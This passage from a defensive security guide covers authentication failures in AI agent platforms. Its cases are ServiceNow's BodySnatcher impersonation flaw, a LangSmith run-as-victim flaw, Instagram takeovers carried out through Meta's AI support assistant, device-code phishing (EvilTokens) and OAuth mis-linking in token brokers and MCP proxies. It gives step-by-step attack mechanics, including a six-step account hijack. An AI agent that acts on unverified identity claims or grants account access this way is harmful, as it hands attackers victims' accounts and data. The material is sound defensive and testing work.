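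Costello argues that AI agents greatly increase the harm that ordinary security flaws can do, and the details of his case largely support him. He describes the risk from impersonation alone as "relatively minimal". Without an agent, the most he could do was have the chatbot pass a message to a human support worker, under an administrator's name, asking for a new account for a contractor. This worked only at companies that offered live support through the chatbot, he couldn't read any replies, and a cautious support worker might have called the administrator to check. The agent would create the account for anyone who had the administrator's email address and the shared secret, and its only check was a question that the attacker could answer.

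The causes, however, were old. Willing points out that the attack needed no clever prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that a model reads. A conventional workflow that could write to any table would have been just as dangerous behind the same faulty linking. The language model made the attack easier by accepting a request in plain English and carrying the new account's identifier from one step to the next. It also gave ServiceNow a reason to ship everyone an example tool that could create any record in any table, which few developers would write as a chatbot topic.

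The agent also stayed within the permissions of the user it was acting for. Costello got an administrator's powers because he named an administrator, and the agent let him use them from a chat interface that had previously offered a short menu of tasks. If he had named Dana, the agent could have used only her permissions, which might still have exposed customer records but wouldn't have given him control of the platform. A company can reduce the damage by limiting what its agents can do, but an attacker who impersonates a user can still do whatever the agent is allowed to do for that user.

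Costello's post also calls BodySnatcher "the most severe AI-driven security vulnerability uncovered to date", but it offers no comparison to support this and ends by promoting AppOmni's own product for protecting ServiceNow's agents. The technical account is more reliable than the ranking, since ServiceNow itself rated the flaw critical and credited Costello with discovering it. The theft of Drift's tokens did more harm, because BodySnatcher has no known victims.

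### Why single sign-on would have come too late

After the demonstration, one suggestion was to make every user sign in through the company's identity provider, so that the attacker couldn't log in to the new account with a password. Costello argues that this would have interrupted only his particular ending. An attacker who controls an agent with administrator permissions could tell it to switch direct login back on. He could also do without an account, either by having the agent do all the work or by having it create a new programming interface that reads and changes records without any sign-in. (Account recovery can be the target itself, as in the takeovers of Instagram accounts through an AI assistant.)

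Requiring a second factor when the account was linked would have stopped the attack before the platform accepted the attacker's claim to be an administrator. Even if all of a customer's employees used two factors to reach ServiceNow's web pages, the chat interface was another way in and required no proof of identity.

ServiceNow already had ways to confirm who is asking. Its documentation for the text-message integration describes a linking method that asks for a PIN and a one-time code. For callers to its AI voice agents, *Explore authentication factors for AI voice agents* says that multi-factor authentication is on by default and advises against relying on security questions alone for sensitive tasks. According to Costello, an administrator can require a second factor for any provider, but changing the setting isn't enough. The script that does the linking must also contain the code that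 sends the challenge and checks the answer, or the settings page will show a protection that doesn't exist.

Costello told The Stack that customers can do little about such flaws and rely on the vendor to fix them. That seems right for BodySnatcher, even though the setting was available. To use it, a customer would have had to know that installing an AI application had added new providers to a chatbot interface, and that those providers linked people by email address alone.

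Requiring a second factor when a user links a chat account may not protect that user if the integration's secret is stolen later. Suppose Dana has linked her chat account properly. An attacker who steals the secret may be able to send a message that names her account, and the platform would find a valid link and have no reason to prompt anyone. The integration therefore still needs a strong secret, unique to each customer and preferably used to sign messages rather than sent with them. For risky actions, the platform can also ask the linked user to authenticate again.

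### An agent that ran as someone else

A flaw in another agent platform shows that a platform can identify a user correctly at sign-in but lose that identity before the agent starts. LangSmith Agent Builder, a LangChain product now called LangSmith Fleet, lets people create agents without writing code and connect them to services such as Slack and Gmail. In *Executing AI agent on behalf another user in LangSmith Agent Builder (Resolved)*, the security researcher 0xn3va explains how one user could run an agent as another and so use that person's connections.

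Agent Builder correctly authenticated the user who sent each request. It then wrote that user's identity into a stored record for the job, or "run", along with settings the user had supplied. A separate program, the worker, later read the identity from the record and ran the agent as that person, without authenticating anyone itself.

The server didn't check the settings against a strict list of permitted fields, so it stored extra ones too. A user couldn't directly replace the protected part of the record that held the identity, because the server overwrote it. But the researcher could add a field whose name differed only by an invisible character. A later step removed that character before saving the record, which left two fields with the same name. The database kept the last one, which was the researcher's, so the record now named the victim.

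0xn3va calls this the root cause, but it wasn't enough on its own, because the agent also needed a key to reach the victim's connections. Agent Builder renewed such keys when they were about to expire. It read the expiry date from the old key without checking the key's signature, then created a new key for the user named in the record. So an attacker could use a fake, expired key to get a real one for the victim.

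The agent now ran as the victim, who had no access to the researcher's agent, so it couldn't load its own tools. The platform let only an agent's owner edit it, but the owner could also change the field that recorded who owned it. The researcher delayed the run by ten seconds and made the victim the owner during the delay.

In the test, the agent read messages from the victim account's Slack channel. A real attacker would have needed the victim's user ID and tenant ID (a tenant is one customer's separate area on a shared platform), but the victim would not have had to do anything. The connections belonged to the user's account rather than to individual agents, so an agent built to summarize web pages could have reached every service the victim had connected. The researcher reported the flaw on 6 February 2026, and LangChain fixed it the same day. LangChain found no evidence that anyone had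 exploited it.

ServiceNow did not require users to prove their identity. LangChain's server did, but it stored the verified identity where the user's own input could overwrite it. A second factor would not have helped there, because the attacker signed in as himself. A safer design stores the verified identity apart from anything the user can send and rejects any field the server doesn't expect. The worker can also check a signature on the identity before it starts the agent.

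### Tests a reviewer can run

With permission and two test accounts, a reviewer can send the assistant a request from one account while claiming to be the other. Depending on the integration, the reviewer may make this claim through a display name, the email address in a chat profile, or a field in the request. A secure platform will ignore the claim, treat the sender as a guest, or require a sign-in to the second account. If the assistant returns the second account's records instead, anyone who can send that request can act as that user.

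The test is worth repeating in a new private conversation, since the Discord agent failed only there, and again after the second account is linked, because some platforms require proof only once. The reviewer should also start a risky action as the second account and try to approve it from the first. On a platform that stores jobs for later, the reviewer can also submit a job with an extra identity field to see whether the server refuses it. If the server accepts the job, the reviewer should check which user the stored record names.

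A company with more than one installation can easily find shared secrets. It lists every integration's secret on each installation and compares them, preferably by fingerprint (a short value calculated from each secret) so that the secrets don't end up in a spreadsheet. If a freshly installed system has the same secret as the production system, the vendor probably ships it to everyone. A match between production and a copy of production proves nothing, because the copy includes the secrets. A company with a single installation can ask the vendor how it generates each secret. Once a secret has been replaced, a message with the old one should fail.

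The last test is to list every active agent, including those that nobody has deployed, and note which tools each one has and who may start it. ServiceNow's administration tools flag agents that nobody has used for more than 90 days, but they won't flag an example agent installed last week. Agents that can write to arbitrary tables or assign roles deserve attention first, and the simplest remedy for one without a purpose is to switch it off.

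The platform's register of agents may be incomplete. In a survey of more than 3,700 security leaders that ServiceNow published in October 2026, 29% said their teams had found unregistered agents running in production. ServiceNow sells software for keeping such registers, so it benefits from a high figure. A reviewer can check a particular company by comparing the agent names in its execution logs with the register.

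## Resetting passwords and changing account details through an AI assistant

If Dana loses her phone and can't complete her usual sign-in, her company might let an AI assistant help her get back in. The assistant would need permission to change her identity records, such as her password or her recovery address, the email address or phone number that receives a code when she can't sign in. Until now, the assistant has relied on those records to obtain a token. Here, a mistake can change the records themselves, so that every later token carries Dana's name but serves someone else.

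### Recovery as a second front door

Every platform needs a way to restore access for people who forget a password or lose a device. IDPro, an association of identity professionals, treats the check that restores access as a form of authentication. It gives the example of a bank that examines a customer's driver's license and compares the photograph with the person at the counter. A forger might fool the bank, but IDPro considers large-scale fraud much less likely there than at a purely online service.

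If an intruder gets Dana's recovery address changed to his own, he can request a password reset, receive the code and choose a new password. When he signs in with it, the identity provider opens a session for "dana-4471" unless it also requires something he lacks, such as her phone. Single sign-on then gives him access to everything connected to her account, including the assistant. The assistant already has her consent and a refresh token, so he can ask it for the Harlow records.

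### How the Instagram takeovers worked

In December 2025, Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* announced an AI-based recovery process with "simpler verification", better recognition of familiar devices and locations, and an optional selfie video. In March 2026, the company said it was extending its AI support assistant to all Facebook and Instagram accounts and letting it reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*.

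Attackers found that the assistant would help with other people's accounts too. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, described a video that hackers had posted on the messaging service Telegram, and Security Affairs' *Instagram Account Hijacks Expose the Security Risks of AI-Powered Support* filled in the last steps:

1. The attacker used a VPN, a service that hides where a connection comes from, to appear to be in or near the target's home town.
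2. He requested a password reset for the target's account and chose to chat with the assistant.
3. He gave the target's username and asked the assistant to link a new email address, which was his own.
4. The assistant sent a one-time code to that new address.
5. He typed the code into the chat, and the assistant offered him a password reset.
6. He chose a new password and took over the account.

The news site TechCrunch confirmed that the code had reached the attacker's mailbox.

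The code in step 4 showed that the person in the chat could read mail at the new address. This check catches typing errors when the real owner adds an address, but it does not establish who owns the Instagram account. Nothing else the attacker supplied established that either, because a username is public and a VPN can imitate a location. Proof of ownership would have required something that only the owner was likely to have, such as access to the old mailbox or a device on which she was still signed in.

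Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes the mechanism a little differently. According to the letter, the system emailed a reset link to an address that had never belonged to the account because it hadn't properly compared that address with the one on file. In both descriptions, the attacker chose where the proof of account ownership was sent.

Some attackers may also have beaten the selfie check. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* cites a report by the blog CyberSec Guru that attackers used AI video generators to turn victims' public photos into realistic selfie clips. This claim comes from one blog, and Meta's letter doesn't mention it.

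### Six weeks of takeovers

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. Telegram users had discussed the flaw since March, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), which credits 404 Media. Instructions spread more widely on 31 May. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said on 1 June that the issue was resolved, but The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reported that hijackings continued a day later.

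The hijacked accounts included the Obama White House account, dormant since 2017, and that of John Bentivegna, the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force. Hackers posted pro-Iranian material on both. They also took the accounts of the beauty retailer Sephora and of Jane Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta. Hackers targeted short usernames as well because they can resell them.

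Meta reported 20,225 affected people to Maine. Isaac and Tan (2026), in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, cite internal Meta documents seen by The New York Times, which show that the attack affected about 34,000 accounts. Attackers breached 20,000 of them, close to the figure Meta gave Maine, and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. In its Nebraska letter, Meta calls the state's count an upper bound because some owners may have reset their own passwords through the tool. The same caveat presumably applies to Meta's total.

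Attackers appear not to have taken over accounts that had two-factor authentication. Meta's letter states that an attacker could log in only if the owner hadn't enabled it, and the hackers said their method failed on accounts that had it. Engadget corrected its story on 10 June to say that these accounts received password resets but their owners kept control of them, which may explain much of the gap between 34,000 and 20,000. CPO Magazine's *Hackers Hijacked Instagram Accounts by Tricking Meta AI Support Chatbot* mentions victims who believed that the assistant had bypassed their second factor. Meta and the hackers had little reason to agree, so their agreement is stronger evidence.

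The second factor helped because the attack ended at an ordinary sign-in, where Instagram still required it. If the assistant had also been able to replace a lost phone as the second factor, the attacker could have requested that next.

### What Meta changed

Meta disabled the tool, High Touch Support, and removed the faulty code on the day the problem was discovered. It also canceled outstanding reset links and required the owners of potentially affected accounts to authenticate before regaining access. The company promised to compare email addresses with existing account information before any reset, and to review similar recovery processes across its platforms.

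The internal documents suggest that Meta's response was narrower. According to Isaac and Tan, the company decided to "leave all products on" and pause one experiment, a chat for forgotten Instagram passwords. Meta had a reason to keep the products running, since it credits its automated support with a 30% rise last year in the number of US and Canadian users who recovered hacked accounts. A later Swedish article, Dagens PS's *Hackare fick Metas egen AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton*, reported that the same function was about to reach more countries.

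Meta's planned check works only if it compares the new address with those on file before the conversation began. In the video, the assistant linked the new address first and then offered the reset. If the program checks the account record at that point, it will find a match, because the assistant has just added the address.

### Whether the AI was at fault

In its letter, Meta said that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and attributed the failure to a bug in a separate code path. Stone told The New York Times that some back-end checks had failed and that the AI agent itself wasn't the cause. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, was far more critical of Meta, but he also saw little sign of an attack on the model and thought the trick hardly counted as prompt injection. He advised companies against setting up a support bot in a way that lets someone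 take over an account with a single request.

Dan Moore of the identity company FusionAuth told CPO Magazine that the bot "verified nothing about who was asking". He took the case as evidence that authorization is a harder problem for AI agents than authentication. His description fits an authentication failure better, though, because owners are allowed to change their email addresses and the assistant failed to establish that the person asking was the owner.

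Others emphasize the AI's role more. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that chatbots are as eager to help as human support staff and as easy to trick. The Decoder called the incident a prompt injection at its core. Inside Retail's *How the Sephora Instagram hack exposed Meta's AI weakness* cites experts who told Reuters they were concerned that companies are giving sweeping authority over account recovery to systems that people can manipulate.

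This was mainly an access-control failure, like the ServiceNow flaw, where an email address supplied by the sender was also accepted as proof. The attack would have worked without a language model if Meta had put a plain web form with a box for "new email address" in front of the same code. If Meta had kept the chatbot but properly checked account ownership, the attacker could not have gotten a reset, however he worded the request. The hacker in the video didn't need a clever story or hidden instructions, because he asked for something the tool was built to do.

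That doesn't excuse the decision to use an AI assistant. A human support worker might have hesitated when someone asked in a chat window to change the email address on the Obama White House account. Human staff would also have worked more slowly than the assistant, and Meta's count works out to an average of up to 460 takeovers a day between 17 April and 31 May. A web form would have been just as fast, but Meta was advertising the assistant as a safeguard. A March post quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta AI product marketed as boosting support and safety* said the company's AI could prevent takeovers by noticing a new location, a changed password and profile edits together. The VPN would have hidden the new location.

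### NIST's rules for recovery

NIST's authentication guidelines, SP 800-63B-4 (July 2025), contain detailed rules for account recovery. They apply to US federal services, so Meta doesn't have to follow them, but a reviewer can use them to judge any recovery process.

If Dana forgets her password but still has another way to authenticate, NIST doesn't treat this as recovery. She is adding a new means of sign-in, and the service must first authenticate her at the strongest level her account supports, or at the level where she will use the new method if that is lower. Recovery begins when she can no longer authenticate at the level she needs. NIST recognizes four general methods:

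- A saved recovery code, which the user receives in advance and keeps offline. It must contain at least 64 random bits, and it works once.
- An issued recovery code, which the service sends to a recovery address when the user needs it. It must have at least six random digits and expires after 10 minutes by text message or voice call, or 24 hours by email. Codes sent by post last 21 or 30 days.
- A recovery contact, a trusted person whom the user named earlier and who receives a code on her behalf.
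- Repeated identity proofing, in which the service again checks evidence such as an identity document and confirms that it matches the account.

One recovery code is enough to regain an account that supports only single-factor sign-in. An account that supports two factors needs two codes obtained by different methods, one code plus a factor the user still has, or repeated identity proofing. Dana has lost her phone but knows her password, so she also needs one recovery code. An emailed code would meet the rule, but it proves only that someone can read her mail, and a thief with a stolen mail token can do that.

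NIST also requires a service to verify any new recovery address by sending it a confirmation code, as Meta's assistant did. That code makes the address eligible to receive recovery codes, but it doesn't replace the proof a person needs to recover an account. NIST describes issued codes as going to "a claimant-chosen address". In context, this means an address chosen from those the user has already set up, but a hurried developer could read it as any address.

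A service may also offer its own recovery method, such as dealing with a support agent, if it bases the method on a risk analysis and documents it. An AI assistant could be one such method. But if the service has never checked the owner's identity, as with most social media accounts, NIST requires the successful use of a recovery code or recovery contact. On a plain reading, a conversation alone isn't enough to recover such an account.

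### Dividing the work between the model and the program

A language model is good at the part of recovery that people find confusing. It can work out that "my authenticator thing is gone" means a lost second factor, explain which proofs will do, and help someone find an old recovery code. Ordinary code should make every decision that gives access. An assistant for Dana's company might have only these three tools:

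```
start_recovery(username)
submit_code(recovery_id, code)
request_new_address(recovery_id, new_address)
```

The first tool has no field for an email address. The program sends the code to the addresses on file, so an attacker who fully persuades the model still can't redirect the code. The second tool compares the code, counts failed attempts and enforces the expiry time, and the model never receives the correct code. The third tool can't run until the program has recorded enough proofs for that account.

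| Step | Who should do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the problem and explain the options | The model | A mistake here costs time but gives nobody access |
| Choose where a code goes | The program, from addresses on file before the request | The person in the chat may be the attacker |
| Check codes and decide whether the proofs suffice | The program | The result must not depend on wording |
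| Notify the owner and start any delay | The program, automatically | An attacker could talk the model out of it |
| Handle a person who has lost every proof | Trained staff, following a documented procedure | No fixed rule covers the case |

NIST requires a service to send a notice after every account recovery, with instructions for anyone who didn't request the recovery. The service must support at least two notification addresses per account and send the notice to all of them, except postal addresses in most cases. A program that replaces Dana's old address and then notifies "the addresses on the account" may reach only the intruder, so it should copy the list of addresses before changing anything.

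NIST doesn't require a delay and notes only that recovery may involve long waits, but a delay is sensible when someone wants to replace a recovery address without access to the old one. The platform could wait, say, three days before sending recovery codes to the new address, and meanwhile send the old addresses notices that include a way to object. An objection should freeze the change and send it to a human reviewer, because a thief may control the old mailbox. The platform can skip the wait if the user is signed in with both factors when making the change.

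A delay also does little to protect an account that nobody watches. Nobody had posted from the Obama White House account for nine years, and possibly nobody was reading its old mailbox, so only a demand for proof would have protected the account.

A reviewer can check most of this with two test accounts. The reviewer uses a browser that has never signed in to the second account and asks the assistant to link a new email address to that account, then reset its password. The request should fail before any code goes to the new address. The reviewer should then link an address legitimately and repeat the test to see whether that address can receive a recovery code immediately and whether the old address was notified.

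The clearest warning in production logs is a password reset sent to an address added minutes earlier. Owners may also notice problems, as Wong did when she saw repeated reset attempts and the app kept logging her out. Complaints like these are a reason to check the recovery logs, even if each sign-in looks normal.

The platform should also restrict connected agents after a recovery. The authorization server can refuse to issue new tokens to Dana's assistant until she has signed in with a newly registered second factor, so that an intruder who gets past recovery reaches her account without also reaching everything she has connected to it.

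## Getting the user's consent for a new connection

An intruder who can't sign in as Dana may still get into her mail by getting her to approve the access. The approval is safe only if Dana started the request, the program is the one she thinks it is, and the tokens go to that program.

### Connecting the assistant to Dana's mail

When Dana clicks "Connect mail", the assistant starts the authorization code flow, the exchange of a temporary code for tokens. It adds PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), an extension that ties the exchange to the program that began the flow. The assistant first creates two long random values, the "state" and the "verifier", and stores them with Dana's session. It then calculates a hash of the verifier, a fingerprint that nobody can practically turn back into the original. This hash is the "challenge". The assistant sends her browser to the authorization server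 with a request like this invented one:

```
response_type          code
client_id              sales-assistant
redirect_uri           (the assistant's callback page)
scope                  mail.read offline_access
state                  k7Qx2v...
code_challenge         9fTzLw...
code_challenge_method  S256
```

1. The authorization server checks that the sales assistant registered this redirect address. It signs Dana in, or recognizes her session, and shows her the consent screen.
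2. Dana agrees. The server sends her browser to the redirect address with a code and the same state.
3. The assistant compares this state with the one it stored for the browser that has just arrived.
4. The assistant sends the code and the verifier straight to the authorization server, along with its own credentials.
5. The server hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge. If they match, it returns an access token and, because the request included "offline_access", a refresh token.

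Checking the redirect address prevents an attacker from collecting Dana's code by copying the assistant's request and putting his own site in the redirect field. The server should compare the whole address character by character, because a rule that accepts any page on the assistant's site might accept one that an attacker can write to.

The state prevents a flow that starts in one browser from finishing in another. Without it, an attacker could start connecting his own mailbox, stop just before the last redirect, and get Dana to open that final link. The assistant would attach his mailbox to her account and might save her drafts there. The assistant should refuse any connection that he starts and Dana finishes, because her browser arrives with a state that isn't in her session.

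PKCE protects an authorization code that has leaked, for instance through a server log or another app on the same phone. The thief doesn't have the verifier, so the server won't give him tokens.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) adds a risk before the flow begins, because the MCP server gives the assistant the link where the user signs in. A hostile server can supply a script or a command instead of a link. MCP's security guidance requires clients to accept only ordinary web links, which must be encrypted except in local testing, and never to open them through a command shell.

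### Approving the wrong application

Phishing means tricking people into giving away access, traditionally by getting them to type a password into a fake page. Consent phishing works through the genuine sign-in page. An attacker registers an application with a name like "Meeting Notes for Sales" and sends Dana a link that starts its authorization flow. She signs in, confirms the prompt on her phone and clicks "Accept". The authorization server then sends the code to the attacker's application, which exchanges it for tokens.

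The flow's protections all work as designed, but they protect an application from outsiders, and here the application itself is hostile. The attacker registered the redirect address, and his application created the state and the verifier.

The consent screen is Dana's only chance to notice the attack, but the attacker chose the name and logo it shows. The permission wording doesn't help much either. An article in The Hacker News, contributed by the security vendor Reco, explains that "Read your mail" covers every message and attachment the user can open, and that access "when you're not present" means a long-lived token. Reco sells software that monitors such approvals, so its warnings about how common they are deserve some skepticism, but anyone can check the wording on a real consent screen.

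The company never decides whether it trusts the application. It can fix this by requiring an administrator's approval before an unknown application can get mail, files or customer records. An administrator looking for past cases will find the list of connected applications more useful than the sign-in log, where everything looks normal. A bad application is likely to be recent and unfamiliar, with broad permissions and only a few users, who may all have approved it within an hour of the same email.

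### A code typed on another screen

Some devices can't easily show a sign-in page. For televisions, printers and command-line programs, OAuth has a separate procedure, the device code flow. Suppose Dana's company also runs a version of the assistant on a remote server that has no browser:

1. The program asks the authorization server to begin. It receives a long device code, which it keeps, and a short user code, which it displays.
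2. Dana opens the authorization server's device page on her laptop, types the short code, signs in and confirms.
3. Meanwhile the program presents the long code to the server every few seconds. Once Dana has finished, the server answers with tokens.

This flow doesn't send the browser back to the program, so there is no redirect address to check and the program has no chance to compare the state. The server gives the tokens to whoever holds the long code. An attacker can therefore start the flow himself and send Dana the short code with a reason to type it in. Microsoft (2025) reported that a group it calls Storm-2372 had apparently used this trick against governments and businesses since August 2024. It stressed that the weakness is in an industry standard and that it had found no flaw in its own code.

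Device codes last only 15 minutes, so in early attacks a code sent by email had usually expired by the time anyone read it. A phishing service called EvilTokens got around this limit in 2026. According to Microsoft, the victim clicked a link about an invoice or a shared document and landed on a page that only then requested a code. The page often copied the code to the clipboard and offered a button that led to Microsoft's real device page. A victim who was already signed in only had to paste the code and confirm.

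The security company Huntress was among the first to trace the attacks. The EvilTokens phishing service made its first public post on Telegram on 16 February 2026, and Huntress found the first compromised account three days later. Between 2 and 19 March, Huntress counted 344 affected organizations in five countries, including 26 construction firms and 18 law firms. Huntress can see only the companies it monitors, so its count is a minimum. By September, Microsoft put the total at more than 12,000 inboxes in over 10,000 organizations, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft disrupts EvilTokens phishing service that gave criminals access to 12,000 inboxes* (2026).

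Criminals paid $1,500 to join, plus a $500 subscription. The service included an AI chatbot that read the stolen mail and suggested whom to impersonate. Microsoft and its partners seized 50 of the service's websites in September, and London police arrested two men, whom they have since released on bail.

The second factor doesn't help, since Dana completes it for the attacker's session. Passkeys don't help either, because they block sign-ins on imitation sites and this site is genuine. Changing the password afterwards may not end the access, because the attacker's refresh token can remain valid.

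The list of connected applications may also show nothing new, since an attacker can run the device flow in the name of a Microsoft application that the company already trusts. The evidence is in Entra ID's sign-in log, which can be filtered by authentication protocol to find device code sign-ins. Microsoft suggests searching for error 50199 followed within five minutes by a success, a pattern that appears when the sign-in pauses for the user to confirm. The strongest sign is a device code sign-in from a hosting company's network. Three addresses at one host, Railway, accounted for about 84% of the events Huntress saw. In some cases the attackers registered a new device within ten minutes, and in others they waited hours before adding mailbox rules that hid or forwarded messages.

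One of Huntress's suggested signs of an attack, a browser description that combines iOS 18 with Safari 26, is unreliable. Huntress treats the pairing as impossible, but genuine iPhones send it because Apple stopped updating the iOS number in that description. An alert built on this sign would also catch employees whose phones connect through a cloud-hosted VPN.

The protocol doesn't check whether the person typing the code is at the device that requested it. That check can't easily be added, so the fix is to block the flow wherever nobody needs it. Huntress also recommends requiring a company-managed device, because the attacker's server won't qualify.

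Blocking the attackers' addresses helps only temporarily. CyberScoop reported that Huntress pushed a rule against Railway's addresses to 60,000 Microsoft customers, some of whom complained that nobody had asked them first. Huntress' *Microsoft 365 Device Code Phishing is Still Evolving* reported 113 successful logins from a different host, BL Networks, over two days in April.

### Finishing a connection that someone else began

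Many developers of AI agents don't want to handle tokens, so they use a token broker, a service that runs the OAuth flow, stores the tokens and uses them on the agent's behalf. The agent keeps only a reference to a "connection", a record linking one user, one agent and one tool. This splits the OAuth client's job between the agent and the broker, and OAuth has no rules for how to do that.

Suppose Dana's assistant comes from an outside developer who sells it to many companies and uses a broker. An attacker who is also a customer can exploit the gap:

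1. He signs in to the assistant as himself and clicks "Connect mail". The broker creates a connection in his name and returns a link to the mail provider's authorization server.
2. He sends the link to Dana instead of opening it.
3. Dana opens it. The authorization server recognizes her session and, if she approved the assistant earlier, may not ask again.
4. The broker receives the code, exchanges it and stores Dana's token in the attacker's connection.
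5. He asks the assistant to summarize "my" mail and reads hers.

This is account mis-linking. The state value should have prevented it, but the broker had tied the state to the connection rather than to a browser session. Dana's session is with the assistant, on a different site, so the broker can't read it. PKCE doesn't help because the broker both starts and finishes the flow.

*Back to the Future*, a 2025 talk by Luo, Wang and colleagues at the Black Hat security conference, examined how common such flaws are. At the same conference a year earlier, some of the same researchers had reported 24 vulnerable platforms, including smart-home systems, voice assistants, workflow tools and language-model services with plugins. A single click could be enough for an attacker to take over a victim's account at a connected service. In 2025 they studied brokers that serve other developers' agents, looking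 for ways an approval meant for one user, agent and tool could end up with another.

They found 16 flaws in seven services, and every service had at least one. Vendors had fixed eight of the 16 by the time of the talk. The researchers chose which services to examine, so the result doesn't give the share of all brokers with such flaws, but the seven included two run by Microsoft and a popular toolset for agents. The flaws were of four kinds:

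| Flaws | What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | One user finished a connection that another had started | Check that the same user starts and finishes |
| 2 | The broker forwarded the code to an address the attacker chose | Accept only an exact, registered address |
| 3 | Several agents shared one client identity, so approving one admitted another | Register each agent separately |
| 6 | The broker sent one tool's code to another tool's server | Give every tool in every agent its own redirect address |

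To prevent the first kind of flaw, the broker can redirect the browser to the assistant after the authorization server sends it back. The assistant tells the broker which user is signed in, and the broker checks that the same user started the connection. This extra redirect needs care because it caused both flaws of the second kind, which were in Microsoft's automation products. Attackers could influence where the browser went next, and the browser carried the authorization code with it. Microsoft rated one flaw critical and the other important.

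The last kind of attack doesn't require the attacker to be a user of Dana's assistant. Luo and colleagues demonstrated it on Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. They built an agent with a fake sign-in service that redirected the victim's browser to the genuine sign-in for the victim's agent. The code came back to an address that both agents shared, and the broker treated it as the attacker's and sent it to the attacker's server. After one click by the victim, the attacker got into an agent that was open only to the victim's company. PKCE helps little here because the broker would send the verifier to the same server.

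Agents in chat tools are harder to fix, because a browser can't easily return the user to a private conversation with a bot. Copilot Studio instead shows a PIN in the browser after sign-in, and the user types it into the chat where she started. If she finishes a connection that an attacker started, the attacker doesn't see the PIN and has to persuade her to send it. Luo and colleagues also suggest the device code flow for chat agents. After EvilTokens, that looks like the worse option, because it doesn't check that the same person starts and finishes the connection either.

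Microsoft published an advisory on mis-linking in 2018. Seven years later, its older broker was safe from it, but services from five other companies were not. A developer choosing a broker should therefore test it with two accounts. The tester starts a connection as the first user, opens the link in a browser where the second user is signed in, and approves. The connection should fail. In a live system, an administrator can compare each connection's owner with the account behind its token. If one person's connection gives access to another person's mailbox, or two users have connected the same personal mailbox, someone should find out why. The mail service's log won't reveal mis-linking, because the requests come from the usual broker with a genuine token.

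### An old approval that admits a new client

Sharing a client identity also causes trouble in MCP. An MCP proxy is a server that gives AI applications access to an outside service, such as a file store. The proxy registers with the file store once and uses that client identity for everyone. The applications register with the proxy, and some proxies let any program register automatically.

Dana connects her assistant through such a proxy. The file store shows her a consent screen for the proxy, she approves it, and the store leaves a cookie in her browser so that it can skip the screen next time. Later an attacker registers his own program with the proxy, giving his own site as the redirect address, and sends Dana a link that starts a connection for that program. When she opens it, her browser goes to the file store, which finds the cookie and skips the consent screen. The store sends the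 proxy an authorization code, and the proxy then issues its own code and sends it to the attacker's site. The attacker exchanges that code for a token to the proxy, which lets him read Dana's files.

Dana saw a consent request from the file store for the proxy, but none for the attacker's program. The Model Context Protocol requires the proxy to show her its own consent page before sending her to the file store. The page must name the client, list the access it requests and show the address that will receive the tokens. The proxy must record each user's approvals separately for each client, so that approving the assistant doesn't also approve other clients.

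The proxy must store the state value in Dana's browser only after she approves the connection on its consent page. If it stores the value earlier, an attacker can build a link that skips the page, and the later check of the state value will still pass. Each state value should work only once and expire quickly, for example after ten minutes.

The July 2026 version of MCP deprecated automatic registration, but proxies that still support it remain exposed. Luo and colleagues recommend giving each agent its own client identity at the outside service, so that the service's consent screen shows the right agent's name. This is clearer for the user, but someone has to register every agent with every service. A proxy with its own consent page needs only one registration, though its developer has to write the page correctly.

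The file store's log lists only the proxy, so a reviewer should check the proxy's own records for recently registered clients with unfamiliar redirect addresses and for tokens without a matching approval. To test for the flaw, the reviewer approves one client and then starts a connection for a second one in the same browser. The proxy must then show a page naming the second client.

### How much to leave to the user

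Requiring an administrator's approval for every application would protect Dana from "Meeting Notes for Sales". An administrator can look up the publisher, ask why a note-taking program needs the whole mailbox, and notice that nobody requested it through the usual channel. But employees would have to wait, and some will paste their mail into an assistant that nobody approved. An administrator with forty requests may also approve them as quickly as Dana would, and each approval can apply to the whole company.

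The approval also does little to stop the other attacks. EvilTokens could use applications that companies already trusted, mis-linking works through an approved assistant, and the malicious MCP client connects through an approved proxy. The customers who lost data through Drift had approved a legitimate integration.

A sensible policy lets users connect applications from known publishers that request only narrow access, such as a name and email address, and sends requests for mail, files, customer records or offline access to an administrator. The administrator should approve each application with specific permissions for the group that needs it, and review these approvals every few months.

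Whether to allow the device code flow is an easier decision. Microsoft recommends blocking it wherever possible, and its security research chief, Tanmay Ganacharya, told IT Brew that most organizations don't need it. The identity company Okta sees workplace uses well beyond devices with awkward keyboards, so blocking it overnight may break some of them. Many of those uses can switch to the full authorization code flow. For example, a command-line program on Dana's laptop can open her browser and receive the code at a local address. The exceptions are mostly meeting-room screens and programs on remote servers.

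The company can check a month or so of its sign-in log to see who uses device code sign-in, move those who can use a browser to browser sign-in, and then block the device code flow for everyone except a few named accounts. Those accounts should have no mailbox and few rights, in case someone using one enters an attacker's code. After that, a refused device code sign-in in the log comes either from a forgotten tool or from an employee who has just fallen for a phishing message, and it is worth calling to find out which.

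## Checking the token at every service it reaches

Dana has signed in, approved the right application and connected her mail, so the assistant holds a genuine token. Most requests no longer involve the authorization server. The assistant presents the token to a service, which decides on its own whether to accept it. If the service skips a check, careful sign-in and consent may not help.

### Seven checks in order

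The mail service should run these checks on every request:

1. Signature. The service must find the issuer's public key through its own list of trusted issuers. If it fetched the key from an address inside the token, an attacker could sign his own tokens and supply a matching key. A token's header can also declare that the token has no signature, and the service must refuse any token that does this.
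2. Issuer. The "iss" field must match the issuer whose key the service has just used.
3. Tenant. When many companies share one identity provider, a valid signature shows only that the provider issued the token for one of its customers. The token must come from the company whose data the request would open.
4. Audience. The "aud" field must identify this service.
5. Expiry. The time in "exp" must still be ahead, and any "not before" time must have passed.
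6. Scope. The token must permit this kind of action.
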